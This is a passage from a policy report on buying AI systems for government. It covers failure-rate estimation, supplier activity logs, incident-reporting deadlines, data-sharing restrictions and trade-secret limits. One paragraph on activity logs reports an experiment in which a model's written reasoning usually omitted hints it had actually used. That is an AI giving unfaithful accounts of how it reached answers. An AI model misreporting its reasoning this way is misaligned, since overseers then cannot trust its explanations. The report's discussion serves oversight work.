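The agency can estimate how much its log misses by checking some letters independently. Suppose the assistant sorts 5,000 letters in a month and caseworkers report 40 failures. An auditor who hasn't seen their reports checks a random 500 letters and finds ten failures, four of which caseworkers had already reported. This suggests that caseworkers report about 40 per cent of failures, and that the true total is around

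40 × 10 / 4 = 100.

Ecologists estimate fish populations in much the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With only ten failures, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 per cent, so the agency should combine several months of audits before correcting its figures. Even a rough audit would show within a few months that the reporting rate had fallen from 90 to 30 per cent.

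### Why AI strains the growth model

The Crow-AMSAA model describes one system that engineers gradually repair. When a supplier replaces the underlying AI model, much of the old failure history no longer applies, because the new model can have different faults.

Suppose the supplier in the worked example installs a new model at hour 1,000, and it has as many early failures as the old one did. It fails ten times in its first 100 hours, whereas the old curve predicted three or four. By then it is failing about every 14 hours. An analyst who fits a single curve to all 1,100 hours would get a β of about 0.78 and a time between failures of about 23 hours. The curve would still show improvement even though reliability had halved.

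Counting operating hours from zero for each new model avoids this error but leaves less data. If the assistant runs for 160 hours a month, fails every 28 hours and gets a new model monthly, each model will produce about six failures, too few to reveal a trend.

Repairs can also cause new failures. Let *h* be the number of failures per week from a known fault, *d* the share of them that a fix removes, and *r* the number of new failures per week that the fix introduces. The weekly total then changes by

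*r* − *dh*.

If a system misfiles five handwritten appeals a week, a fix that prevents four of those errors but causes six misfiled complaints raises the weekly total to seven. Mechanical repairs can have side effects too, but retraining a model can change how it handles every kind of letter at once. If the supplier checks only handwritten appeals, it will judge the fix successful and close the failure report.

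The model treats failures as independent events, but AI failures tend to cluster. One badly adjusted scanner can spoil five letters in an afternoon. If the 50 failures in the worked example came in ten such batches, they would provide about as much evidence as ten independent failures, and the wide interval of 0.34 to 1.20 would apply. Counting each batch once would solve the statistical problem but hide how many claimants the batch affected, so the log should record both the cause and the number of letters for each batch.

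The growth curve is therefore most useful when the supplier keeps the same model for a year or more and improves the software around it. If the supplier replaces the model every few months, the agency would learn more from a table of failures per 1,000 letters, broken down by release and kind of letter.

### Activity logs under paragraph (f)

To find the cause of a failure, engineers need to know what the system did. Paragraph (f) of the final GSA clause gives the government some of this information for agentic systems. Zava reports that the summary must cover access by human reviewers, as well as the intermediate actions, routing decisions and retrieved sources already mentioned. The supplier must provide the summary and an administrative audit trail through a documented programming interface. Agency staff can therefore collect the records automatically every night instead of asking for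 them after a failure.

Suppose the assistant sorts claimants' letters, sending half to a small model and half to a larger one. In a month, it misfiles 60 letters. The records show that the small model handled 45 of them and the larger model 15. The small model is failing three times as often, so the engineer should start there. The records don't prove that the model is the cause, since it may receive harder letters. She can check by sending the same 60 letters to the larger model.

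The clause's warning that these summaries don't faithfully explain the model's reasoning is well founded, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for an answer it reached some other way. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. If the assistant's summary gives the writer's angry tone as the reason for filing a letter under complaints, the engineer should treat that as a guess and test it by removing the angry sentences and running the letter again. Records of which model ran and which files it opened are more trustworthy, because ordinary software can log these events without relying on the model's explanation.

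A larger weakness is that paragraph (f) covers only what the system records, so a supplier that records less has less to hand over. GSA's stricter March draft set a minimum that included a rationale for each routing decision, and direct links and relevant excerpts for the sources used. The final text also allows a product to lack a required capability when the agency awards the contract, but the supplier must then make its best effort to develop the capability and provide some interim means. Zava recommends obtaining a summary during the pilot to see what is missing. The agency could go further and use the order to list the fields it needs, starting with the release identifier and the time of each action.

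Privacy rules can make the logs less useful. The June draft called for audit logs that track processing without capturing government data, according to Letson and colleagues. This protects claimants, but an engineer who sees only that the assistant filed item 8,841 as a complaint at 10.14 a.m. can't tell that the handwriting was faint. The March draft had let people look at government data where strictly necessary to provide the system or respond to incidents, but a supplier could reasonably be unsure whether one misfiled appeal was enough reason to look. A reference number in the log would let the agency find the letter in its own files and decide what to show the engineer.

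Suppliers also have to keep the logs long enough. The March draft required them to keep relevant logs for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data, and Pullin and colleagues found this period unchanged in June. The rule didn't cover ordinary failures. A claimant who waits five months for a decision before learning that her appeal went astray would probably find the logs gone. A benefits agency should require the supplier to keep them at least until the deadline for challenging a decision has passed.

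### How soon the supplier must report

Both GSA drafts required the supplier to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours of discovering it, to both the contracting officer and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks. The supplier then had to send daily updates until it had resolved the incident. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*, put the March draft's deadlines at between one hour and 72 hours. The one-hour figure probably comes from FedRAMP, whose incident procedures have required cloud providers to report within an hour. The March draft gave those procedures priority wherever they conflicted with the contract.

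Daily updates make sense while an intruder may still be inside a network. But if a fault in a model takes six weeks to repair, the agency would receive 42 updates, most of them reporting no change. A weekly update on the search for the cause would be more useful.

The June draft had a separate rule for emergency changes. Letson and colleagues say it required immediate notice, while Pullin and colleagues say notice of unplanned changes and security emergencies was due "as soon as practicable". Under the second description, an engineer could arguably finish repairing a fault before giving notice.

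Neither Will nor Zava mentions the 72-hour incident report when describing the final clause, so an agency should check whether its contract requires one and add the requirement if necessary. The 72-hour deadline in the final text covers only material violations of the clause, and a system can fail badly without such a violation. If the supplier has handled the data properly and made reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy, the agency may have to rely on the seven-day notice of a material change that degrades performance. Zava reports that when an upstream developer withdraws a model, the supplier has five business days from receiving the developer's notice to pass it on.

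Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the product rules. A serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition covers harm from a system that works badly even when no attacker is involved, but it doesn't cover near misses.

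| Rule | What triggers it | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA drafts, March and June | Confirmed or suspected security incident | 72 hours from discovery, then daily updates | Drafts only, never in force |
| GSA final text | Material change that degrades performance, weakens guardrails or increases bias | Seven days from identification | In force since 19 October 2026, in contracts containing the clause |
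| GSA final text | Material violation of the clause | 72 hours | Same |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days at most; ten for a death; two for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Postponed in practice, because the high-risk rules are |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | In force since 2 August 2025 |

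Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU agreed in 2026 to postpone the rules that define and govern them. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, the duty would probably not cover the letter-sorting assistant if it only classified incoming documents.

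When Article 73 applies, it will also protect evidence. The provider must investigate the incident, and until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This can delay a repair slightly, but engineers can't reproduce a failure on a release that no longer exists. A buyer could similarly require the supplier to keep a working copy of each failed release until both parties have closed the report. The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to keep any logs they control for at least six months, twice the minimum in GSA's drafts.

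Article 55 applies to upstream developers whose general-purpose models the Act treats as posing systemic risk. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or fundamental rights. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaching Article 55 since 2 August 2026.

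Neither article requires a company to send the buyer a copy of its report. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European defence ministry has to write any failure-reporting duties for them into its contracts.

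## Information the government gives back to the supplier

A supplier has to reproduce a fault before it can repair it. Once the letter-sorting assistant is in use, the agency has the misfiled letters and the caseworkers' corrections, and it knows what else changed that week. The supplier may have only a ticket number and a time. To refine the system, the supplier therefore also needs information from the government, but the rules that protect government data restrict what the agency can share.

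Failed cases are the most useful thing to return, but the supplier also needs to know how many cases the system handled correctly. Suppose the assistant sorts 4,800 typed letters and 200 handwritten ones in a month, and misfiles 48 of the typed and 12 of the handwritten. It failed on 1 per cent of the typed letters and 6 per cent of the handwritten, so handwriting is the greater weakness. If the agency sent back only the 60 misfiled letters, an engineer might start with the typed ones because there are more of them.

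Corrections also need some explanation. A caseworker who moves a letter from the complaints queue to the appeals queue may be correcting the model's error or clearing a colleague's backlog. If the supplier treated every move as a correct label, and 20 of 60 moves were made to clear a backlog, a third of the labels would be wrong. Retraining the model on them would teach it new mistakes. The agency could prevent this by having staff choose a reason for each move from a short menu.

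Information about operating conditions helps the supplier because a fault may lie outside the model. If the agency switches to a cheaper scanner without telling the supplier, the supplier could spend weeks searching the model for a problem the scanner caused. The agency's own test results also help, although a supplier that receives the failed test cases can tune the next release to pass them.

### The ban on training with government data

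Letson and colleagues report that GSA's June draft prohibited suppliers from using government data to train, fine-tune or otherwise improve a language model, including one run by another company. The draft also barred suppliers from using the data to inform their marketing, sales or strategy. The changes Will describes in the final text don't include a relaxation of the training ban, but an agency should check the wording in its own contract.

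The draft's definition of government data, which the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement quotes in full, covered almost everything the agency might want to send back. Data inputs included prompts, documents and instructions submitted by or for the government. Data outputs included the model's answers, logs and "corrections, annotations, or other modifications" to the inputs. A caseworker's decision to move a letter to another queue would probably count as a data output.

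There are good reasons for a ban. Claimants put medical and financial details in their letters to obtain a benefit, and they haven't agreed to help build a commercial product. Models can also memorise text they are trained on. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and some contained names and contact details. The June draft required suppliers to delete government data when the contract ended and to certify the deletion. A supplier can easily delete a file, but to be sure of removing what a model learned from one letter, it would generally have to retrain the model without that letter.

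The ban on using government data to improve models also blocks improvements the agency may want. A supplier with an agreed plan for monthly retraining, like the plans the FDA approves for medical devices, would need special permission to follow it. Tillipman (2026), in *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, explains that the June draft allowed suppliers to use government data to perform the contract, to support the product and for anything else the contracting officer authorised in writing. Because the draft separately prohibited model improvement, the authorisation should expressly mention retraining and say that the retrained model will serve only this agency.

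The draft also called for "eyes off" handling of government data, which meant automated processing without human review, access controls that stopped the supplier's staff from viewing the data, and encryption. An engineer could keep the assistant running under these rules but might never be able to look at a letter it had misfiled. The final text is more practical. Will reports that it lets firms providing hosting, technical support, security or maintenance access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. The agency can avoid arguments about what is necessary by stating in its order that engineers may open any letter a caseworker attaches to a fault report.

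### What "government usage context" means

Commercial AI contracts usually let the supplier keep records of how customers use a product and apply what it learns to the product it sells to everyone. A promise not to train on a customer's data may not cover these records. Tillipman calls them "data dust" and gives examples such as abandoned tasks, refused requests and a burst of activity at one agency. Any of these might reveal an agency's priorities or what it is likely to buy next, even if the supplier never reads the agency's documents.

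The June draft excluded technical data, such as processing times and token counts (measures of how much text a model handles), from the government's data unless it contained "government usage context", a phrase the draft didn't define. The same token count could therefore be classified either way. The supplier would make the initial decision inside its own systems, and Tillipman pointed out that nothing required it to record that decision.

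The definition of usage context that GSA added to the final text closely follows a test she had proposed. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, usage context is a record, or several records taken together, that exists because the government used the model under the contract. It must also reveal how the government works or reasonably support a "material inference" about its nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods.

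Under this definition, the average time the product takes to read a page across all its customers is ordinary technical data. The number of letters the benefits agency sorts each day is probably usage context, because it reveals the agency's workload. If that number jumps from 1,000 to 2,400 in the week after the agency quietly tightens a rule, anyone with the supplier's figures could guess that something has happened. The monthly totals engineers need to calculate failure rates are therefore likely to be protected too. The supplier can still use them to repair this agency's assistant, but not to plan its own business.

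The definition leaves room for dispute over how significant an inference must be to count as material. Tillipman had also asked whether the test should consider what a record reveals about the ordering agency or about the government as a whole, since a figure that reveals little about the government may reveal more about one office. She told Will that the final definition helps clarify the line, but there was "still a lot of work to do in this area". An agency could settle many of these questions before award by asking the supplier to list every type of record it keeps and state how it classifies each one and when it deletes it.

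### Which improvements the terms allow

Suppose an engineer investigating misfiled appeals finds that the assistant shrinks large scans, which blurs the handwriting. She can correct this for the agency as part of the contract. But the supplier sells the same assistant to 40 insurance companies, whose customers also write by hand. The engineer learned from government letters that handwritten pages should be kept at full size, although that lesson contains no government information.

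Tillipman describes a similar case, in which a supplier studies where government users abandon a task and discovers a general design principle. She argues that the June draft didn't specify when applying such a lesson stopped being a use of government data.

| What the supplier wants to do with the agency's data | Position under the June draft |
|---|---|
| Repair an outage under a support contract | Allowed |
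| Rewrite the agency's instructions after studying its misfiled letters | Probably allowed as support, if staff may read the letters |
| Retrain a model for this agency alone | Prohibited without written authorisation |
| Retrain a model that it sells to other customers | Prohibited |
| Plan a sales campaign around the agency's rising workload | Prohibited |
| Apply a general lesson to other customers' products | Unclear |

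A strict answer to the last case would leave either the insurers with a known fault or the agency with a special version that fewer people use and test. A lax one would let a supplier describe almost anything as a general lesson. Tillipman's solution borrows from US procurement rules on conflicts of interest. If the same staff or systems handle both government data and general product development, officials could infer that the supplier has misused the data. The supplier could rebut this with dated product plans, separate teams or other evidence that it developed the improvement independently.

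Running two separate teams would work well for a large company, but a supplier with six engineers can't do it. For small repairs, the contract could let the supplier describe the lesson in one sentence and reuse the lesson once the contracting officer confirms that the sentence contains nothing about the agency.

### Paying suppliers with data or a test report

Some military buyers have treated information as something valuable they can offer suppliers. The US Department of Defense's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department merged into a larger office in 2022, tried to buy AI more quickly by working closely with industry. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Modernized Acquisitions Accelerate DOD AI Development*, the centre's acquisitions chief, Will Roberts, described agreements in which the government compensated a company with temporary access to defence data or with a report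 on how well its product had performed in tests.

Access to military sensor data or a government test report could be worth more to a young company than a small cash contract. Few companies can collect such data themselves, and a test report could help them improve the product and sell it. Even after the company returns the sensor images, its model keeps what it learned from them, so the agreement has to say whether the company may take the trained model away and sell it.

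The government reveals less by sharing a test report than by sharing the images themselves. If the report shows that a system recognised 91 per cent of vessels by day and 64 per cent at dusk, the supplier's engineers know what to work on without seeing any images. The report may still be secret, because knowing that the system struggles at dusk would also help an adversary.

Roberts, an official, described what the centre could do. He did not say how many agreements there were or report any results, so his account is not evidence that companies compensated in this way built better systems.

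### Ukraine's Brave1 programme

Ukraine has gone much further in giving developers information from the front. Brave1, a government programme that has connected defence companies with the armed forces since 2023, launched a scheme called Test in Ukraine in 2025. The Washington think tank CEPA reports that foreign developers can use it to test drones, robots, AI and electronic warfare equipment in conditions close to combat and get direct feedback from front-line users on how they performed. A company sends its product to Ukraine and trains the crews online.

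In January 2026 Brave1 added the Dataroom, a secure platform for training and testing AI models on battlefield data. It runs on Palantir's software and launched with visual and thermal images of aircraft, particularly the Shahed drones that Russia uses to attack Ukrainian cities, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine launches platform for testing AI models based on frontline data* (2026). Service members collect the data. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, Ukrainian defence companies can apply to train, test and validate their own models on it, for tasks from recognising a drone to steering an interceptor towards it. They must first complete a security compliance procedure.

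Foreign partners have separate arrangements. In March 2026 RBC-Ukraine reported that a Ukrainian defence ministry platform let models learn from labelled photographs and video without giving their developers direct access to sensitive databases. The defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine had millions of annotated frames from tens of thousands of combat flights. Britain has signed an agreement for access to the Avengers AI Labs database, which draws on thousands of cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle-winning technology*.

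The ministry's announcements document the Dataroom's partners, data and conditions of entry, and report that more than 100 companies are using it. The evidence for its effect is much weaker. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine claims in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* that real-world data makes target recognition significantly more accurate, shortens response times and improves interceptor drones. This is plausible, since a model trained on clear daytime photographs would probably struggle with a grainy thermal image, but no published measurement appears to support it.

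A developer could measure the effect of the Dataroom's images by training the same model twice, once with them and once without, and testing both versions on footage from later flights. Later footage matters because Russia keeps modifying its drones, so a model that does well on January's images could miss a type that first appears in June. Better recognition would not prove that interceptors shoot down more drones, because that also depends on the interceptors' speed, their operators and the weather.

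Ukraine can make training on government data the whole purpose of the arrangement partly because the data, such as thermal images of Shahed drones, don't contain personal information like medical histories. The images could still reveal a camera's location and range, so the ministry has to screen the companies that receive them.

### Competition between suppliers

A supplier that receives a year of corrected letters also gains an advantage over its competitors. At 60 misfiled letters a month, it would have 720 difficult examples with the right answers when the agency invites new bids. Tillipman explains that US conflict-of-interest rules require contracting officers to address such unequal access to information before they award a contract.

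The agency could give the same 720 letters to every bidder that meets its security and privacy requirements, but those companies would then learn where the current supplier's product fails. The agency could hide those failures by mixing in several thousand letters that the assistant sorted correctly. The Dataroom reduces the problem by opening the same data to all approved Ukrainian companies. But Palantir provides the platform and also sells military AI, so the ministry needs terms that limit what Palantir can learn from the models other companies train there.

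### The strike on a school in Minab

Secrecy can leave a supplier knowing almost nothing about what its model did. In February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The US military was using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

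Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

Nobody has publicly established that Claude, or any other AI, caused the school to be targeted. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir has an interest in that conclusion, and outsiders can't check it without the investigators' findings.

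A human decision at the end doesn't settle the question either, because the person deciding may rely on what the software displays. A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, which suggests there may have been little time to question a mistaken summary. We can't infer from this average how long anyone spent on the school, because many officers would have worked in parallel and they had probably chosen some targets well beforehand.

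Suppose a model had summarised a file on a building and left out the date of the satellite image. The same fault could affect any customer that uses the model to summarise old records, and the developer could start testing for it the day it heard. If the developer learned that the model had played no part in the incident, it could stop looking for a fault. The Pentagon could answer most of the developer's questions by saying which release was used, what task the model performed, and whether investigators think its output contributed to the incident.

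Even that much could tell an adversary how the US military chooses targets, so there may be good reasons to keep it from the public. Those reasons apply less to sharing it with a few engineers who have security clearance. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses of its models probably hasn't made such a conversation easier.

### Sharing less

The benefits agency could invent 200 appeals, have staff copy them out by hand, and send those to the supplier in place of real letters. Before sending them, it should run them through the assistant. If the assistant misfiles 20 of 200 real appeals but only four of the invented ones, the invented letters are too neat to reproduce the fault. A language model could write the appeals more quickly, but a model trained on real letters might repeat details from them.

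Using invented letters protects claimants' privacy, but the contract may still restrict the supplier from training on them. The June draft's definition of government data included anything the government submitted to the model, as well as synthetic and anonymised data the model produced. The agency should therefore give the supplier written permission to train on the invented letters.

For failure counts, the agency can add a small random number to each figure before sharing it, a method called differential privacy. If each claimant contributes at most one letter and the noise follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1/*ε*, the chance that a count is wrong by more than *k* is

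*e*^(−*εk*).

With *ε* set at 1, about 95 per cent of counts will be within three of the true figure. The supplier might see 10 or 14 misfiled handwritten appeals when there were 12. That is accurate enough to guide a repair, but the noise makes it hard to tell whether any particular claimant is included. The noise does not hide the agency's workload, because a jump from 1,000 letters a day to 2,400 is obvious even if each figure is off by three.

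If the supplier needs the real material to understand a fault, a few of its engineers can get security clearance and examine the material on government premises. They can then send their colleagues a description of the fault without the secret details. However, clearance can take months, and the engineers who understand the underlying model may work for an upstream developer that has no cleared staff. Their colleagues may also need a detail that the cleared engineers can't disclose.

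The last option is to retrain the model without the data leaving the agency, much as the Ukrainian defence ministry's platform does for foreign partners. The supplier sends its training program to the agency, which runs it on the misfiled letters and returns only the test scores. The retrained model also stays inside the government's systems, because it may have memorised some of the letters. The agency must save the failed cases before the logs are deleted. On USAi, GSA's platform for federal agencies, each agency manages its own users' interaction data, but the platform automatically deletes the logs after a limited period.

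An agency can retrain an open-weight model without asking its developer for anything more. The developer of a closed model may agree to run it in a secure government cloud but will rarely share the weights, so the agency can usually change only the model's instructions, filters and data sources.

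## What suppliers can withhold, and whom the contract does not reach

A developer usually has the right to refuse to share its weights. US law protects valuable business secrets, and the standard rules for buying commercial products seldom require a company to disclose them. A prime contractor can withhold other records for the same reason. It may also be willing to share but have little information, because the upstream developer never signed the government's contract. The agency's records are incomplete in both cases, but the remedies differ.

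### What makes something a trade secret

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily work it out, and if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner doesn't have to register it, and the protection lasts as long as the secrecy does. A supplier that gives a document to a customer without a promise of confidentiality can lose the protection, so even a supplier that trusts the buyer has reason to be cautious.

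Model weights and source code easily fit this definition, but so could many of the records an agency needs to judge a release. Engineers might spend a year refining the letter-sorting assistant's standing instructions, which a rival could then copy in a minute. A list of known hazards would be useful to a rival's sales staff. The supplier can label any of these a trade secret, and often nobody checks the claim unless a dispute reaches court.

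### What the government may do with what it receives

Data rights determine whether the government may use, copy or share the technical information a supplier delivers. In US defence contracts, these rights depend largely on who paid for the development.

| Category | When it usually applies | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | The government paid for all the development | Use, copy, change or publish the information, and let anyone else do the same |
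| Government-purpose rights | The government and the supplier shared the cost | Use and share it for government work, including work by a competing company, but not for commercial purposes |
| Limited rights (technical data) or restricted rights (software) | The supplier paid for everything | Use it internally, with narrow exceptions for sharing |
| Commercial licence | The supplier sells the product to the public | Whatever the supplier's usual licence allows, if that is lawful and meets the government's needs |

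Government-purpose rights normally turn into unlimited rights after five years. Civilian agencies have a similar system without that category.

The government's rights can differ between parts of a system. If the Navy pays a company to label 50,000 images of vessels and train the company's existing commercial model on them, the Navy could have unlimited rights in the labels but only a commercial licence for the model. The definitions that determine these rights predate today's AI models, so a contract should state expressly how it treats model weights.

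Agencies usually get the weakest rights in commercial products because other customers have paid for most of the development. The benefits agency's supplier, which also sells to insurers, would charge far more if one buyer could pass the design to a competitor. Under US purchasing rules, agencies generally take the same licence as the public and don't require a supplier of commercial software to provide technical information that it doesn't customarily give other customers. An agency that wants more has to negotiate for it before signing and should expect to pay.

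GSA's March draft was close to this rule because it asked for "existing commercial documentation or disclosures". A supplier that had never measured its system's accuracy on handwriting would have had no document on it to provide.

An agency can also hold unlimited rights in a document, such as a test report, but never receive it because it didn't order it as a deliverable. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that missing technical data was one of the obstacles to the military repairing its own F-35 fighters. The programme had made the relevant purchasing decisions many years earlier.

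An agency can own part of an AI system and still be unable to use it alone. Letson and colleagues explain that under both GSA drafts, the government owns "custom developments" while the supplier keeps the underlying model. The March draft's definition included changes to a model from training or fine-tuning. If the supplier adapts a closed model to the agency's letters, the agency owns the adaptation, but it might not run without the base model, which the agency has no right to copy. Zava reports that the final clause also requires the supplier to delete custom developments, including fine-tuned weights, when the contract ends, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that wants to keep them should send that instruction well before the contract ends.

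### When a journalist asks for the documents

Once a federal agency holds a supplier's document, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a company. Courts used to ask whether disclosure would cause the company substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). It held that commercial information is confidential at least where the owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private.

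The agency must also reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, unless another law forbids disclosure. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies generally warn a company before releasing information it has marked as confidential, and the company can sue to stop them. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year.

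GSA's March draft added a promise that the government would keep confidential documents to itself "absent specific legal requirements". A valid records request is such a requirement, so suppliers depend on Exemption 4 more than on that promise. They should mark only the sensitive pages, because stamping every page of a report "confidential" makes it harder for officials to tell which ones deserve protection.

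The agency's own test results are probably easier to obtain. If caseworkers run 1,000 letters through the assistant and count the failures, the agency has produced the figures itself rather than obtaining them from a company. A claimants' group could then learn from the agency how often the assistant loses appeals, even though the supplier's test report stays private.

### The exception in the GSA clause

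The March draft had no exception for trade secrets, even though it let the government request documents on the system's "decision-making processes, logic, and operational parameters". Under the June draft, the supplier did not have to disclose proprietary source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell & Moring interpreted this change as a direct response to industry's concerns.

Will describes the changes in the final text but doesn't mention any to the exception, so it may well have survived. An agency should still check the clause in its own contract before relying on the documentation duties. The final clause still calls for suppliers to provide, on request, documents and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles". Will reports that GSA cut the list of those principles, so it may be unclear to suppliers which ones they are supposed to have tested.

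GSA also widened the protection for a supplier's other material. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, "background data" now includes proprietary content and knowledge bases that existed before the contract or that the supplier developed independently of it. The final text excludes the underlying background data from the outputs the government owns. If a faulty entry in the supplier's own guide to benefits law causes the assistant to misfile appeals, the agency owns the wrong answers but has no claim to the guide.

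The June draft let suppliers withhold model weights, source code and trade secrets. The first two matter least to a benefits agency. Few agencies could learn anything from a model's weights about how it handles handwritten appeals. The exemption for trade secrets matters most, because a supplier could apply the term to test results, hazards and instructions. The US Department of Defense limits a similar problem by requiring bidders to list, before award, the technical data and software on which they will claim restrictions. A civilian agency could likewise require each bidder to name the records it intends to withhold, then choose another bidder if the list includes something essential.

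### What each party stands to lose

Suppliers have reason to fear that information they give a government will be stolen. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. Model weights that cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars to produce can fit on a portable disk, and a thief who copies them can run the model without paying to develop it. Competitors can also get a supplier's information legally, because agencies hire outside firms to help read technical documents, and some of those firms compete with the supplier or advise companies that do.

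A supplier's secrecy can leave the buyer unable to defend a system's results, as happened to Houston's school district. The district rated teachers with scores from EVAAS, a statistical system owned by the software company SAS, and used the ratings in decisions about dismissals. SAS treated the calculations as trade secrets, so neither the teachers nor the district could check a score. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due-process claim to proceed because they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify.

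The judge accepted that SAS might be entitled to its secrets and didn't order it to publish anything, but he reasoned that a public body still couldn't base dismissals on those secrets. A benefits agency can apply the same reasoning when it buys a system. If a claimant could lose money because of a record the agency will never see, the agency should use a different product or leave that decision to its staff.

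### Inspection, evaluators, escrow and summaries

A supplier can let agency engineers read sensitive records on its premises but not copy them. This works well for a specific question, such as whether the training data included handwriting, but badly for a record that changes every month, because someone has to visit again after each release.

Inspectors also need to know that the system they examined is the one in use. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire where security-cleared staff examined the code in its telecoms equipment for the British authorities. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that staff still couldn't confirm that the code they inspected was the code running in British networks.

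A cryptographic hash can help an agency check that the AI model in use is the one its inspector examined. The hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one of the model's parameters produces a different fingerprint. The inspector records the fingerprint of the file she examined, and the agency compares it with the fingerprint of the file on the live server. The comparison is only as reliable as the person who calculates the second fingerprint, and that person works for the developer if the model runs on the developer's own computers.

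An independent evaluator can examine the secret material and give the agency only its conclusions. This suits a small agency with no engineers. However, an evaluator that the supplier chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so the agency should choose the evaluator even if the supplier pays. Evaluation may also be too slow. If it takes four weeks and the supplier issues a release every month, each report will arrive just as the release it describes is replaced.

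Under an escrow agreement, the supplier deposits its code, weights and documents with a neutral company, which hands them to the agency if a specified event occurs, such as the supplier's bankruptcy. Storage is cheap, since a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a year of monthly releases would need about 1.7 terabytes. But a deposit made when the contract is signed soon goes out of date, and a prime contractor can't deposit a closed model that it rents. The agency also can't read the deposit while the supplier is in business, which is when the agency has to decide whether to accept the next release.

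The cheapest compromise is a summary, but the supplier chooses what goes into it. The agency can discourage omissions by reserving the right to check a random sample of the full record. Suppose the supplier's log contains 200 faults and its summary leaves out or misdescribes 20 of them. If an agency engineer picks 20 entries at random and compares them with the summary, the chance that she finds at least one of the bad entries is

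1 − C(180, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 0.89,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. If the summary misrepresents only two faults, the chance falls to about 19 per cent. Spot checks would therefore expose a habit of leaving things out but could easily miss one deliberate omission. She must also draw the sample from the complete log, which means that the supplier has to number its entries as it makes them.

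For most civilian purchases, a summary with each release and two or three unannounced spot checks a year seem to offer the best value. The agency could reserve outside evaluators for major versions and use escrow for systems it couldn't quickly replace.

### Where a duty stops

None of these arrangements binds a company that has not agreed to them. Suppose the benefits agency's contract requires notice whenever anyone retrains the model inside the assistant. The prime contractor, which owes the notice, is an integrator, the company that combines the model, instructions and data sources into a product. The integrator rents the model through a cloud company, which has its own agreement with the upstream developer.

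The duty to give notice binds the developer only if the integrator puts it into its contract with the cloud company and the cloud company puts it into its agreement with the developer. Lawyers call passing the duty down this way flow-down. The agency generally can't enforce an agreement it didn't sign, so it can penalise the integrator for a missing notice but can't make the developer send one.

A small integrator may be unable to pass the duty on to its AI provider. Baker Botts, a law firm, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would be responsible for its AI provider's compliance with the whole clause, even though it rented the model under a standard online agreement that it couldn't negotiate. The company could be committed to giving the government notice when its provider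 hadn't agreed to give it any.

Large companies object too. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir told GSA it was "irrational" to hold a platform provider to the rule's standards for models the provider doesn't control. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that contractors couldn't compel commercial providers to disclose a system's intermediate steps in the detail GSA wanted.

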